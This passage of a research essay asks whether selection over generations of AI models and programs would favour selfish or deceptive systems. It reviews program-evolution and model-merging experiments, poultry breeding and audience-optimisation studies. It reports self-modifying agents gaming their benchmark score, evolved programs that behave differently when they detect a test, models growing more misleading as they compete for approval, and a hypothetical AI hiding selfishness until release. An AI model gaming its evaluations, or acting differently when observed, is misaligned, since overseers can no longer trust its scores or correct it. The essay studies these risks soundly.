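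The quality of the language model that writes the programs can matter more than the length of the search. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on packing 26 circles, the model with 1.5 billion weights reached an average total of 2.10 after about 307,000 programs. A model with 8 billion weights reached 2.635, close to the best known result, after about 33,000.

Developers can also direct variation by asking the model for the kind they want. Bhan and colleagues saw some programs falling back on random search, so they discouraged such mutations. They also used cheap models for the early rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 for the later ones, because they found that the last improvements needed a stronger model.

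A shared mutation operator can make unrelated programs alike. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of one type have the symmetry that FunSearch's researchers noticed, yet all three runs that found a complete set of this type found a symmetric one. The score did not reward symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute it to FunSearch's tendency to favour short programs and language models' tendency to write code as people do. If every AI in a future population shared a fault, the cause could likewise be that the same model wrote them all, rather than competition among them.

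### When the search selects for luck

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design and tried about 2,500 others. It reduced the weighted error on held-out tests from 3.53% to 2.53%. The best probe the researchers designed themselves scored 2.50%, and the difference is within the noise.

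But the held-out gains were smaller than the gains on the score that the search was optimising. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of this gap to noise. A probe's quality depends on the random numbers used to start its training, so some designs scored well by luck. If 2,500 designs were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 0.3 percentage points, the best would appear about one point better than average, but its offspring would inherit none of this advantage. In Price's equation, the transmission term would cancel a large selection term. The researchers reduced the problem by training each design several times.

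The same search shows that a trait can get worse when the score leaves it out. The score did not count jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the original probe missed 2.4%, an early evolved probe missed 42.3% and the final one missed 11.3%. Some of this difference may reflect where each probe's alarm threshold happened to lie. Even so, the two evolved probes had better overall scores but were worse at something their designers cared about, although there was no conflict of interest between the probes and their users.

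Harmless oddities can also spread. Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and other obscure ideas. Kramár and colleagues think the cause was an instruction for the language model to make crazy suggestions.

### Training the author during the search

In all these searches the language model stays fixed, so a program's failure cannot make the model that wrote it more or less honest. AlphaEvolve has sped up some of the code that trains Gemini, but a faster calculation with the same result does not change what Gemini learns. Most of the programs under selection are also too simple to have a character. For example, a function that ranks lists of digits cannot deceive users or plan ahead.

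ThetaEvolve also trains the model that writes the programs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which gradient descent makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received high rewards. At each step, ThetaEvolve draws 32 parent programs from its archive and has the model write 16 children for each. An evaluator scores all 512 children, and ThetaEvolve uses the scores both to select which programs stay in the archive and as rewards to adjust the model's weights.

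One of the system's penalties is a negative reward for any child identical to a program already in the archive. Without it, the model could have earned high rewards by repeatedly copying the best program. This differs from nature, where a perfect copy of a successful parent is a success.

Training usually helped. These are average results for the 1.5-billion-weight model over three runs, where the untrained version ran for three times as many steps:

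| Problem | Trained during the search | Untrained, three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.350 | 2.099 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.641 | 1.677 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 0.481 | 0.492 |

The third row is an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that training consistently improves results, although the best single run on that problem came from the trained version. With the larger model, training improved results on all four problems they tried. After training on circle packing, the small model also did better than the original model on other problems without further training, so it had learned something general about improving programs.

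Training could not replace the archive. When every attempt had to start from the initial program, the trained model did much worse than an untrained model with an archive. Wang and colleagues explain that a very good program is almost impossible to write in one go, so the search has to reach it in small steps.

The model itself is still not evolving by the earlier criteria, because it has no rivals. But the population of programs is now its training environment, so selection among the programs can indirectly affect its weights. If the archive filled with programs that exploited a flaw in the score, training would reinforce the model's tendency to write them, and that tendency might carry over to other tasks as the useful skill did. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a flawed score carries the same risk, so the archive would at most increase it.

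### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) comes closer to what Hendrycks has in mind, because the things that reproduce are agents. Each agent is a program that gives a fixed language model instructions, tools and a procedure for working on code. An agent reproduces by editing a copy of its own program. The system tests these changes, unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, a hypothetical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

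Its agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Some agents gamed their score instead of getting better at the task.

The system adds a new agent to the archive only if the agent runs and can still edit code, since an agent that has lost this ability could not produce offspring. It discards all others. A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, but a low score does not remove it from the archive. Because the system culls agents based on their ability to reproduce, it is a partial exception to the claim that nothing in training rewards an AI for its own copying.

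The exception is narrow because the agents can't edit the code that maintains the archive and chooses the parents, so they can't assign themselves more offspring. They gain by harming one another only in the sense that each parent chosen leaves less computing time for the rest.

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for whole clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, so an agent can be valuable because its descendants do well, even if its own score is mediocre.

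Selection could affect character in such systems, even though the language model's weights never change. An agent's instructions are passed to its descendants and influence how the model behaves. Suppose one agent's instructions include reporting every failed test and another's do not. If honest reports lowered the score, that instruction would tend to die out, even if no one decided to remove it. A developer could notice the loss by reading the agents' code, but it would be much harder to notice the loss of a disposition stored in billions of weights.

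### Where each system stands on the four questions

| System | What varies | What offspring inherit | What the search removes | Who sets the criterion | Where gradient descent comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Short functions | Code and ideas from two parents | Faulty functions; the weaker half of the islands | Researchers | Training the fixed language model |
| AlphaEvolve | Whole program files | All of the parent's code except the edited lines | Programs that fail early tests; weaker rivals in the archive | Whoever writes the evaluator | Training the fixed models; sometimes inside the candidates |
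| Sander's system | Whole programs | Whatever the model keeps of the champion | The worse of champion and challenger | The researcher | Training the fixed model |
| ThetaEvolve | Programs | All of the parent's code except the edited lines | Low-ranked programs once the archive is full | Researchers | Training the model before and during the search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | The parent's code with its own edits | Agents that can't run or edit code | Researchers | Training the fixed language model |

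Programs in the first four systems have parents and face culling, but they are not agents, so they don't support a prediction about selfish AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine does select among agents, but its rules give an agent few ways to benefit by harming another. People wrote the score in all five systems, so the objection's third claim, that developers choose the reward, still correctly describes who is in charge. However, the jailbreak results show that a score written by people can still produce results that nobody chose.

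## Controlled experiments: inheritance and selection over generations of models

None of the merging systems described earlier retrains a merged model before using it as a parent. Gilestro (2026), a biologist at Imperial College London, ran an experiment that includes this retraining step. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* applies population genetics, the mathematics of how inherited variants spread and disappear, to models that learn from earlier models or are made by merging them. Its tests use simulated learners, small neural networks and language models, and they vary one thing at a time, which is rarely done in work on systems built for high scores.

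### Model collapse as genetic drift

Models that train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, tend to get worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this decline, called model collapse, as inevitable when no real data are added. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a word appears in one of every hundred answers that a model gives, and the next model trains on 200 of those answers. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn the word or pass it on. For a word that appears in one answer in a thousand, the chance is about 82%.

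Nothing in this process disfavours the word. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that for a simple learner that copies word frequencies, the expected frequency of a rare word stays the same from one generation to the next. The actual frequency wanders by chance, and once it reaches zero it stays there. Biologists call such wandering genetic drift. Both Riis and Gilestro show that the simplest form of retraining is mathematically identical to the Wright–Fisher model, biology's standard model of drift. If H is the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ, and each generation trains on n samples, then on average

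H after t generations = H at the start × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 samples, half the diversity is lost after about 138 generations. Some variants leave more copies than others only by chance, so this is evolution without natural selection.

Some real networks lose variety faster than the formula predicts, and others more slowly. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each successor only on digits its predecessor had generated. Within 15 generations, only one of the thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) remained. This was faster than drift alone predicts, because the network generates common kinds even more often than they appear in its training data. Networks that generate sequences collapsed more slowly than predicted, because they give some probability to outputs absent from their training data.

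Mixing in 10% real digits preserved all thirty kinds. In the simulated learners, m real samples per generation preserve about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, as long as they are a small part of the training set. One real sample preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation protects a small population. Preserving a particular rare skill takes many more real samples. If the skill appears in one real sample in 10,000, a generation with 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of including it.

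### What the filter rewards

Filtering the text before the next model learns from it introduces selection. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained language models with 7 billion weights on their predecessors' text for ten generations, using 50,000 passages each time. Each generation started from the same base model, so it could inherit changes only through the text. Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence types kept 32% of its diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived all ten.

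Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score started at 0.41 and fell to 0.31 without a filter. Discarding 30% of the passages at random made little difference (0.33). Discarding the 30% that a larger language model rated least useful for tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries resulted in a score of 0.48. Both filters removed the same share of passages, so the benefit came from how the passages were chosen.

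Filtering does not always stop models from getting worse when they train on their own output. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), four families of code models trained this way for five rounds, and all of them fell below their starting performance on two programming benchmarks. Having the model itself or an external check review the code before training changed only how far performance fell.

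One of Gilestro's simulations has a filter with no connection to reality. It evolves sixty agents for 80 generations, each agent being a list of 12 traits, and scores them by

score = g × true quality + (1 − g) × agreement with the other agents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent has a quality of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.9. At g = 1, where only quality counts, the first wins. At g = 0.5, where both count equally, the second wins by 0.70 to 0.55. When Gilestro set g to 0, so that only agreement counted, the population settled on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro acknowledges that this follows from the design, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The result still illustrates a weakness in the claim that developers choose what training rewards, because a company that lets its models grade one another has also chosen a criterion,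 though a poor one.

Users may also filter a model's outputs by sharing some and ignoring others. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyse a loop in which the company first picks outputs for training and the public then picks which of the new model's outputs to keep. If the company and the public share any favourites, only those survive. Otherwise, the public's preferences only decide which of the company's favourites survive. For example, suppose a company's joint favourites are formal and cautious answers, while the public likes jokes best and prefers cautious answers to formal ones. The model ends up giving only cautious answers. The proof assumes fixed preferences and perfect training, but it supports the view that the developer's criterion dominates, with variety shrinking as a result.

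### Blending inheritance

In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer, raised an objection that troubled Darwin. Many naturalists then believed that offspring were an average of their parents. Suppose one animal is born with an advantage of 16 units and everyone it could mate with has none. Its offspring have 8 units, its grandchildren 4, and after five generations only half a unit remains, so selection has almost nothing left to favour. Mendel's work supplied the answer: a gene passes on whole or not at all, so some descendants keep the full advantage. (Biologists later showed that Jenkin's conclusion fails even under blending if the same mutation keeps recurring.)

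Averaging weights brings back the problem of dilution. If four models are merged equally and only one has learned chemistry, the merged model receives a quarter of the chemistry model's weight changes. Merging the result equally with another model that has not learned chemistry leaves an eighth. A disposition that only one parent has, good or bad, is diluted in the same way. This is only an analogy, because a quarter of the weight change need not mean a quarter of the skill.

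Gilestro proves a stricter result for children that train on their parents' averaged output. Suppose one of ten parents gives a certain answer once in 10,000 outputs, the other nine never give it, and the child trains on 100 samples. If the samples come from all ten parents, the answer's frequency is one in 100,000 and its chance of reaching the child is about 0.1%. If they all come from one randomly chosen parent, there is a 10% chance of picking the right parent and then about a 1% chance of seeing the answer, which is also about 0.1%, so having ten parents gives no advantage.

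Gilestro compared averaging with routing, which keeps the specialist models separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. On deliberately hard tasks with 7-billion-weight models, the averaged model scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, while routing scored 0.50. Routing avoids dilution because it never combines the specialists into a new model, which also means that it produces no offspring.

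On easier tasks, models merged from specialists scored higher than all their parents. At 7 billion weights they scored 0.87 and the best parent 0.81, and at half a billion they scored 0.65 and the best parent 0.59. Among the smaller models, only the merged ones were competent at all three kinds of task. Biologists call this the Fisher–Muller effect. Sexual reproduction can combine useful variants that arose in different individuals, whereas in an asexual population the lineages carrying those variants compete and one is lost.

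### Populations that grow alike

Repeated merging makes models more alike, which reduces the differences that further merging depends on. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, started with three models from a common base and kept merging the best performers. The best average score on three tests reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped rising. By then the top models' changes from the base were correlated at more than 0.9, which Hu and colleagues compare to inbreeding. When they also merged the best model with the one least related to it, the score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation. That gain is small, but it fits what Abrantes and colleagues saw in a plain genetic algorithm, where crossover sped up early progress and then left the population stuck on a worse solution.

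Models can also converge without merging. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models became more alike by training on one another's output. It also describes an earlier study in which models collapsed faster when a fixed body of text was divided among fewer of them. In Gilestro's longest experiment, gradient descent introduces new differences in every generation.

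### Six generations of language models

Gilestro started three lineages from the same language model, which has 1.5 billion weights. Everything a lineage learns goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanging base. Each generation goes as follows:

1. The child starts with a copy of its parent's adapter.
2. Gradient descent trains it on 300 examples of one new skill and 150 examples of skills its lineage has already learned.
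3. In some versions of the experiment, it then merges with a partner by averaging their adapters.
4. A program tests it on all six skills, and it becomes the next parent.

The skills include answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to, and the lineages learn them in different orders. Offspring inherit what their parents learned in their lifetimes, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals do. Biologists rejected his idea, but what a model has learned is easy to pass on because its weights are a file that can be copied.

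| Merging rule | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the merged model beats the unmerged one | 0.79 |
| Merge for the first two generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with one's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a current member of another lineage | 0.27 |

Compulsory merging with another lineage scored about as well as no merging for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging led at the start, by 0.68 to 0.60, but refusals increased until every merge was refused by the sixth generation. Gilestro expected refusals to rise as partners ran out of new skills to offer, but in further runs with the skills in other orders, they rose over the generations regardless. Scores under compulsory merging also collapsed whether the lineages learned two skills with clashing answer formats early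 or late. The timing of the collapse seems to depend on the adapters' age or on how many skills they hold, which the experiment cannot separate.

Without merging or culling, every lineage has exactly one successor, so all improvement counts as transmission in Price's equation. Gilestro then added culling by replacing the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after each generation. The population's average rose sooner, but the final scores hardly changed. Without merging, the final score was 0.804 with culling and 0.796 without it. With optional merging, it was 0.793 with culling and 0.792 without it.

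This is weak evidence that selection is unimportant, because the curriculum eventually teaches every skill to every lineage. A lineage culled in the second generation for lacking a skill would have learned it by the sixth. Culling can therefore make skills appear earlier, but it cannot add any that the lineages would otherwise have missed. One model that learned the whole curriculum alone also reached 0.80, which Gilestro takes to be the most that one adapter can hold. Selection also had little variation to act on, because there were only three lineages and all were learning the same set of skills.

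Selection matters more when the models aren't also being trained. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, evolved populations of ten models by merging and small random mutations, with no gradient descent between generations. They disabled parts of the system one at a time. Choosing survivors at random lowered scores by an average of 14.68% on three tests, the largest loss from any change. On school mathematics, the score fell from 51.2 to 45.0. Random choice also discards good models, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates what selection adds.

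The two results are compatible because culling adds little to a skill that every lineage learns through gradient descent, but much more to an improvement that only some members have. A disposition that nobody trains for or against would be closer to the second case, so Gilestro's result for skills does not show that selection would have no effect on it.

### Why some models cannot merge

Two populations are reproductively isolated when they can no longer produce viable offspring together. Abrantes and colleagues conjectured that models reach this point when their weights drift too far apart. Gilestro's experiments suggest that the cause is conflict between what the models have learned.

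The clearest tests use small image classifiers. Two classifiers that had learned the same task from different random starts merged almost perfectly once Gilestro matched up their internal units. Matching did not help pairs that had learned conflicting labels for the same images, and the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of conflicting labels rose. Moving further apart during training did not harm merging when the labels did not conflict. Gilestro trained pairs on different classes of image for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each classifier forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50, but averaging the two produced a model that scored 0.955.

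The result was similar in language models. Gilestro taught pairs of models opposite conventions for ambiguous requests such as "sort this list", which doesn't specify a direction. The parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on such questions, while their merged offspring scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. Models trained in different skills merged better after twelve times as much training, although other researchers have reported that long training harms merging.

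Asking both parents the same questions therefore gives some warning of how much accuracy a merge will lose. Across 39 pairs, the more often the parents disagreed, the more accuracy the merge lost, with a correlation of 0.45. The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relationship with the loss. The correlation between the loss and whether the parents' weight changes pointed in the same direction fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared training data but did not conflict. Before that, it was 0.60, and direction had looked like the best predictor.

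If this holds in breeding populations, the pressure to stay compatible would act on models' behaviour. A model that answers in an unusual way would produce poor offspring even if its answers were right, and conformity could spread without anyone rewarding it. Gilestro's lineages do not test this, because the way a model answers never determines how many offspring it has.

### Do dispositions pass down the generations?

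Models can inherit dispositions as well as skills and answer formats, even through data that seem unrelated to those dispositions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to prefer owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained, and that copy produced numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

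The owl-trained models named owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. The first generation trained on numbers named owls 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never named owls in 300 answers. These figures are averages over three lineages. Vo and colleagues picked two of the lineages because the first models in them produced many usable number lists, so a typical lineage might transmit less. All the models also shared the same base, and the preference was harmless.

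A behavioural test can miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that precede each conversation, the tenth generation never named owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction that the owl training had produced. A developer who tested the models only in that setting and culled those that named owls would have removed none.

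Inherited traits do not usually grow stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a superstitious optimism. When each generation started from the original model and was trained on its predecessor's output, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In experiments with generated documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In chat experiments, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but nearly vanished when it was trained on 26. Growth in a trait also tended to make the models incoherent. For example, one model with extreme superstitious optimism produced little but emojis.

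Traits grew reliably only when each model started from its predecessor's weights and was trained by gradient descent to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started from the original model instead. No models competed, so the growth was transmission change, caused by training that pushed in the same direction every round.

These experiments show that models can inherit dispositions as well as skills from earlier models, and that researchers can measure this inheritance. They cannot show which motives would evolve, because no model's disposition affected how many successors it had. Some lineages did leave more successors than others in Gilestro's experiment with culling, but the score measured only accuracy on the six skills.

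## Experiments on traits: what selection and competition favour

In the experiments on model lineages, no disposition changed how many successors a model had. Breeders of farm animals have run experiments, sometimes by accident, in which an animal's disposition did affect how many offspring it had. The results depended on what the breeders measured and on whether they judged animals individually or in groups. Experiments on language models mostly cover related questions, such as what happens when models compete for an audience or work in teams.

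### Domesticated and feral AI

*The Selfish Machine* argues that selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind. In the wild, animals with an instinct to stay alive and gather resources leave more descendants under nearly all conditions, so the instinct keeps evolving. Dog owners, by contrast, put down dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from mating, so aggressive dogs leave fewer descendants.

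The difference is who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people decide which members breed, and feral if the animals have gone back to deciding for themselves. House cats fall in between, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw, and can stop any evolutionary algorithm they start. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions don't depend on the distinction between natural and artificial selection, but they reply that predicting selfishness requires it.

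Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI system can be dangerous. An army that completely controls the reproduction of its AI systems can select for lethality and get lethal systems. Breeders can also produce harmful traits through ignorance. Before they understood the molecular basis of inheritance, their potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich compare opaque neural networks to crops bred without that knowledge, but they see no reason why ignorance of the mechanism should favour selfishness in particular.

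Deception is a harder case for Boudry and Friederich, because an AI that understood how developers choose models could hide its selfishness until after its release. They answer that such an AI is already selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. This is a good reply to a scenario that begins with a scheming AI, but it is weaker if models simply differ in how they behave outside tests, because selecting models by their test results doesn't remove those differences.

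Their largest concession concerns AIs that copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies varied and competed for computing time or money, blind selection could take over, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. That would make the process less Darwinian, but people would still have lost control of the selection criterion.

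Companies competing for customers are not a clear case of either kind. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers hear about crashes, while a customer may never find out that a chatbot misled them.

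### Hens selected as families

Many dog breeders selected for temperament itself. AI developers more often score performance, so an animal bred for its output is a closer comparison. In 1982 William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, started a breeding experiment with White Leghorn hens. He housed each family, the offspring of one father, together in a cage, and then kept or rejected the whole family. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports large changes within a few generations:

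| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival time roughly doubled while the laying rate rose by less than a third. A hen that lives 169 days and lays 0.52 eggs a day produces about 88 eggs, and one that lives 348 days and lays 0.68 a day produces about 237. By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died about as often as unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). This control is imperfect, because birds in single cages can't show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. But mortality fell so steeply that selection must explain much of the drop. The US agriculture department's research service (USDA ARS) later reported that only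 1.3% of group-selected hens died from pecking, although they lived twelve to a cage with untrimmed beaks.

### Hens selected one by one

Muir's experiment with selecting individual hens is better known, but the account of it is less certain. According to the introduction to Prosocial World's 2016 interview with him, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak*, he bred from the most productive hen in each cage of nine, which produced a hyper-aggressive strain, and a photograph of one cage showed three survivors out of nine. On this account, the most productive hen in each cage had been the worst bully and laid more by making the others lay less. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* draws on the same idea to argue that institutions should stop judging scientists as individuals.

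Muir's remarks in the interview don't quite fit this account. He says commercial breeders moved the hens they tested into single cages because they couldn't tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. He also mentions demonstrating his results on a poultry company's birds. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a direct comparison of individual and group selection that started from one base population, and reports that individual selection worsened survival through feather pecking and cannibalism.

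It matters which account is right, because a hen can raise her score by bullying only if she is tested in a shared cage. If testing in single cages produced violent hens, aggression must have accompanied high output for some other reason, or nothing selected against it. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a commercial line of hens, Dekalb XL, in which more than 20 years of selection raised egg production. Over the same period, deaths from aggression and pecking rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

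In Muir's earlier work with flour beetles, the selection criterion more clearly rewarded harm. For his doctorate, he selected beetles that could survive in groups on very little food, and they evolved to grow faster, reach the pupal stage first and eat the slower pupae.

Selecting individuals can also make animals less aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites one experiment in which selecting poultry for body weight reduced aggression, and another in which hens that used their feed efficiently were less aggressive than wasteful ones. A hen that fights less has more energy left for eggs. So selecting individuals can increase or reduce aggression, depending on whether fighting helps or hinders the trait the breeder measures.

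### How much weight the group needs

Muir and colleagues describe individual and group selection as the two ends of one scale:

score = own output + g × total output of cage mates

As g rises from 0 to 1, selection goes from counting only the animal's own output to counting the output of the whole cage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bully lays 250 eggs while her three cage mates lay 100 each, and that in a peaceful cage all four hens lay 200. At g = 0 the bully scores 250 and a peaceful hen 200. At g = 1 the bully scores 550 and the peaceful hen 800. They tie at g = 1/6, and any higher g favours the peaceful hen. For Japanese quail, which also fight and cannibalise one another, Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group 20% of the weight would achieve nearly the best possible response.

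An individual's small effects on others matter because they add up across the group. In the quail, inherited differences in a bird's own growth had a variance of 24.6, while inherited differences in its effect on any one cage mate's weight had a variance of only 1.04. But each bird had 15 cage mates, so the variance of its combined effect on them was 15² × 1.04 = 234, nearly ten times the variance for its own growth.

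Muir and colleagues then bred quail for weight at 43 days and compared two ways of housing them. In one line, all 16 birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other they all had different fathers. A bird that died before weighing counted as zero. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per generation in the first line and 0.13 grams in the second, and mortality was 6.6% and 8.5%. In both lines, the breeders ranked individual birds by an estimated breeding value that also used their relatives' weights, so a bird that injured its half-siblings lowered its own ranking. Muir says in the interview that if all the animals in a group were clones, selecting individuals would be the same as selecting groups.

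The benefit of group selection extends beyond birds. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments in which group selection changed the leaf area of thale cress and the population size of flour beetles, while individual selection changed neither.

These experiments bear on claim 3, that developers choose what training rewards. Breeders chose the selection criterion every time, but sometimes ended up with cannibalistic animals, because they controlled what they measured and not how an animal came to score well on it. The experiments largely don't affect claim 4, that nothing in training rewards a model for its own survival. The hens, quail and beetles all came from ancestors that blind selection had already shaped, so breeders were strengthening or weakening existing instincts. Their results can't show that selection would create such instincts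 in a system that had none.

Group selection can also fail when the animals it produces have to live with others. Muir recounts that Newsham Hybrids, a pig breeding company, used it with great success. New owners, who preferred aggressive pigs, later dropped the lines because the pigs lost fights when farmers mixed them with other breeds. This resembles Hendrycks's argument that competition limits developers' choices, because a cooperative design may do well among its own kind and badly among others.

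### The level at which hybrids keep score

None of the hybrids described earlier scores a team of agents on work they do together. CycleQD, M2N2 and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each candidate alone, as the poultry companies tested their hens. A candidate can't raise its score by sabotaging another, so bullying isn't directly rewarded, but the score also doesn't measure how the candidate would treat other agents. If a developer later puts the winners to work in teams, those agents will have whatever dispositions happened to accompany a high solo score. Muir blames the same mismatch for the poultry industry's slow progress, because breeders tested hens in a different kind of cage from the one farmers kept them in.

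M2N2 is slightly closer to the shared cage, since a model gets more credit for solving a problem when other models fail it, although it cannot make them fail. FunSearch selects between groups when it wipes islands, but the islands contain short functions, not agents. A hybrid that copied or discarded whole teams would be equivalent to Muir's family cages.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes evolved populations of language-model agents in a game where one agent can give away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors have some information about how the recipient had treated others. At the end of each generation, the richer half survive, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated well and ended up richer than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash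 or GPT-4o, even though they were selected for individual success, as were the hens that this kind of selection supposedly harmed.

Reputation can evidently make generosity advantageous even when selection acts on individuals, which is consistent with Hendrycks's account of reciprocity. The selection rule was the same for all three models, so the difference between them came from their training. That gives claim 3 some support, because how developers had trained a model affected the outcome of selection. However, only written strategies evolved in this experiment, while the weights stayed fixed, and results varied between runs.

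### When selection exploits the score

Computer scientists have long known that evolutionary algorithms can satisfy a score in ways that nobody intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, an algorithm had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The algorithm evolved a program that returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The agents that gamed their score in the Darwin Gödel Machine are a recent example.

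Another of their examples is relevant to deception. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, wanted to prevent his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system timed it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway. The programs had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and stop copying there, so they avoided deletion and copied quickly in the main population.

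These programs were far too simple to want anything, yet over many generations they evolved behaviour that defeated a test while the experimenter was selecting against fast copying. This weakens the reply that deception requires selfishness.

But Ofria controlled only part of the selection in his population. The programs copied themselves, so selection favoured fast copying whether he wanted it or not, and his test only added a second requirement. In AlphaEvolve or a merging system, a candidate leaves descendants only if the search copies it, so no comparable selection pressure works against the score. Claim 4 depends on the search controlling the copying. If developers let agents start copies of themselves and only removed the ones that failed an inspection, they would be in a position much closer to Ofria's.

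### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to please an audience. They used two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. The training worked as follows:

1. The model receives a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two competing messages.
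2. Another language model plays twenty people with different personalities, who each choose the message they prefer.
3. El and Zou discard the less popular message and use gradient descent to make the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought.

Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A separate language model then checked the messages for harmful content, such as claims that the source material did not support. These are the results for the second version:

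| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

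Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The increases are usually small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so gaining popularity did not always require more deception.

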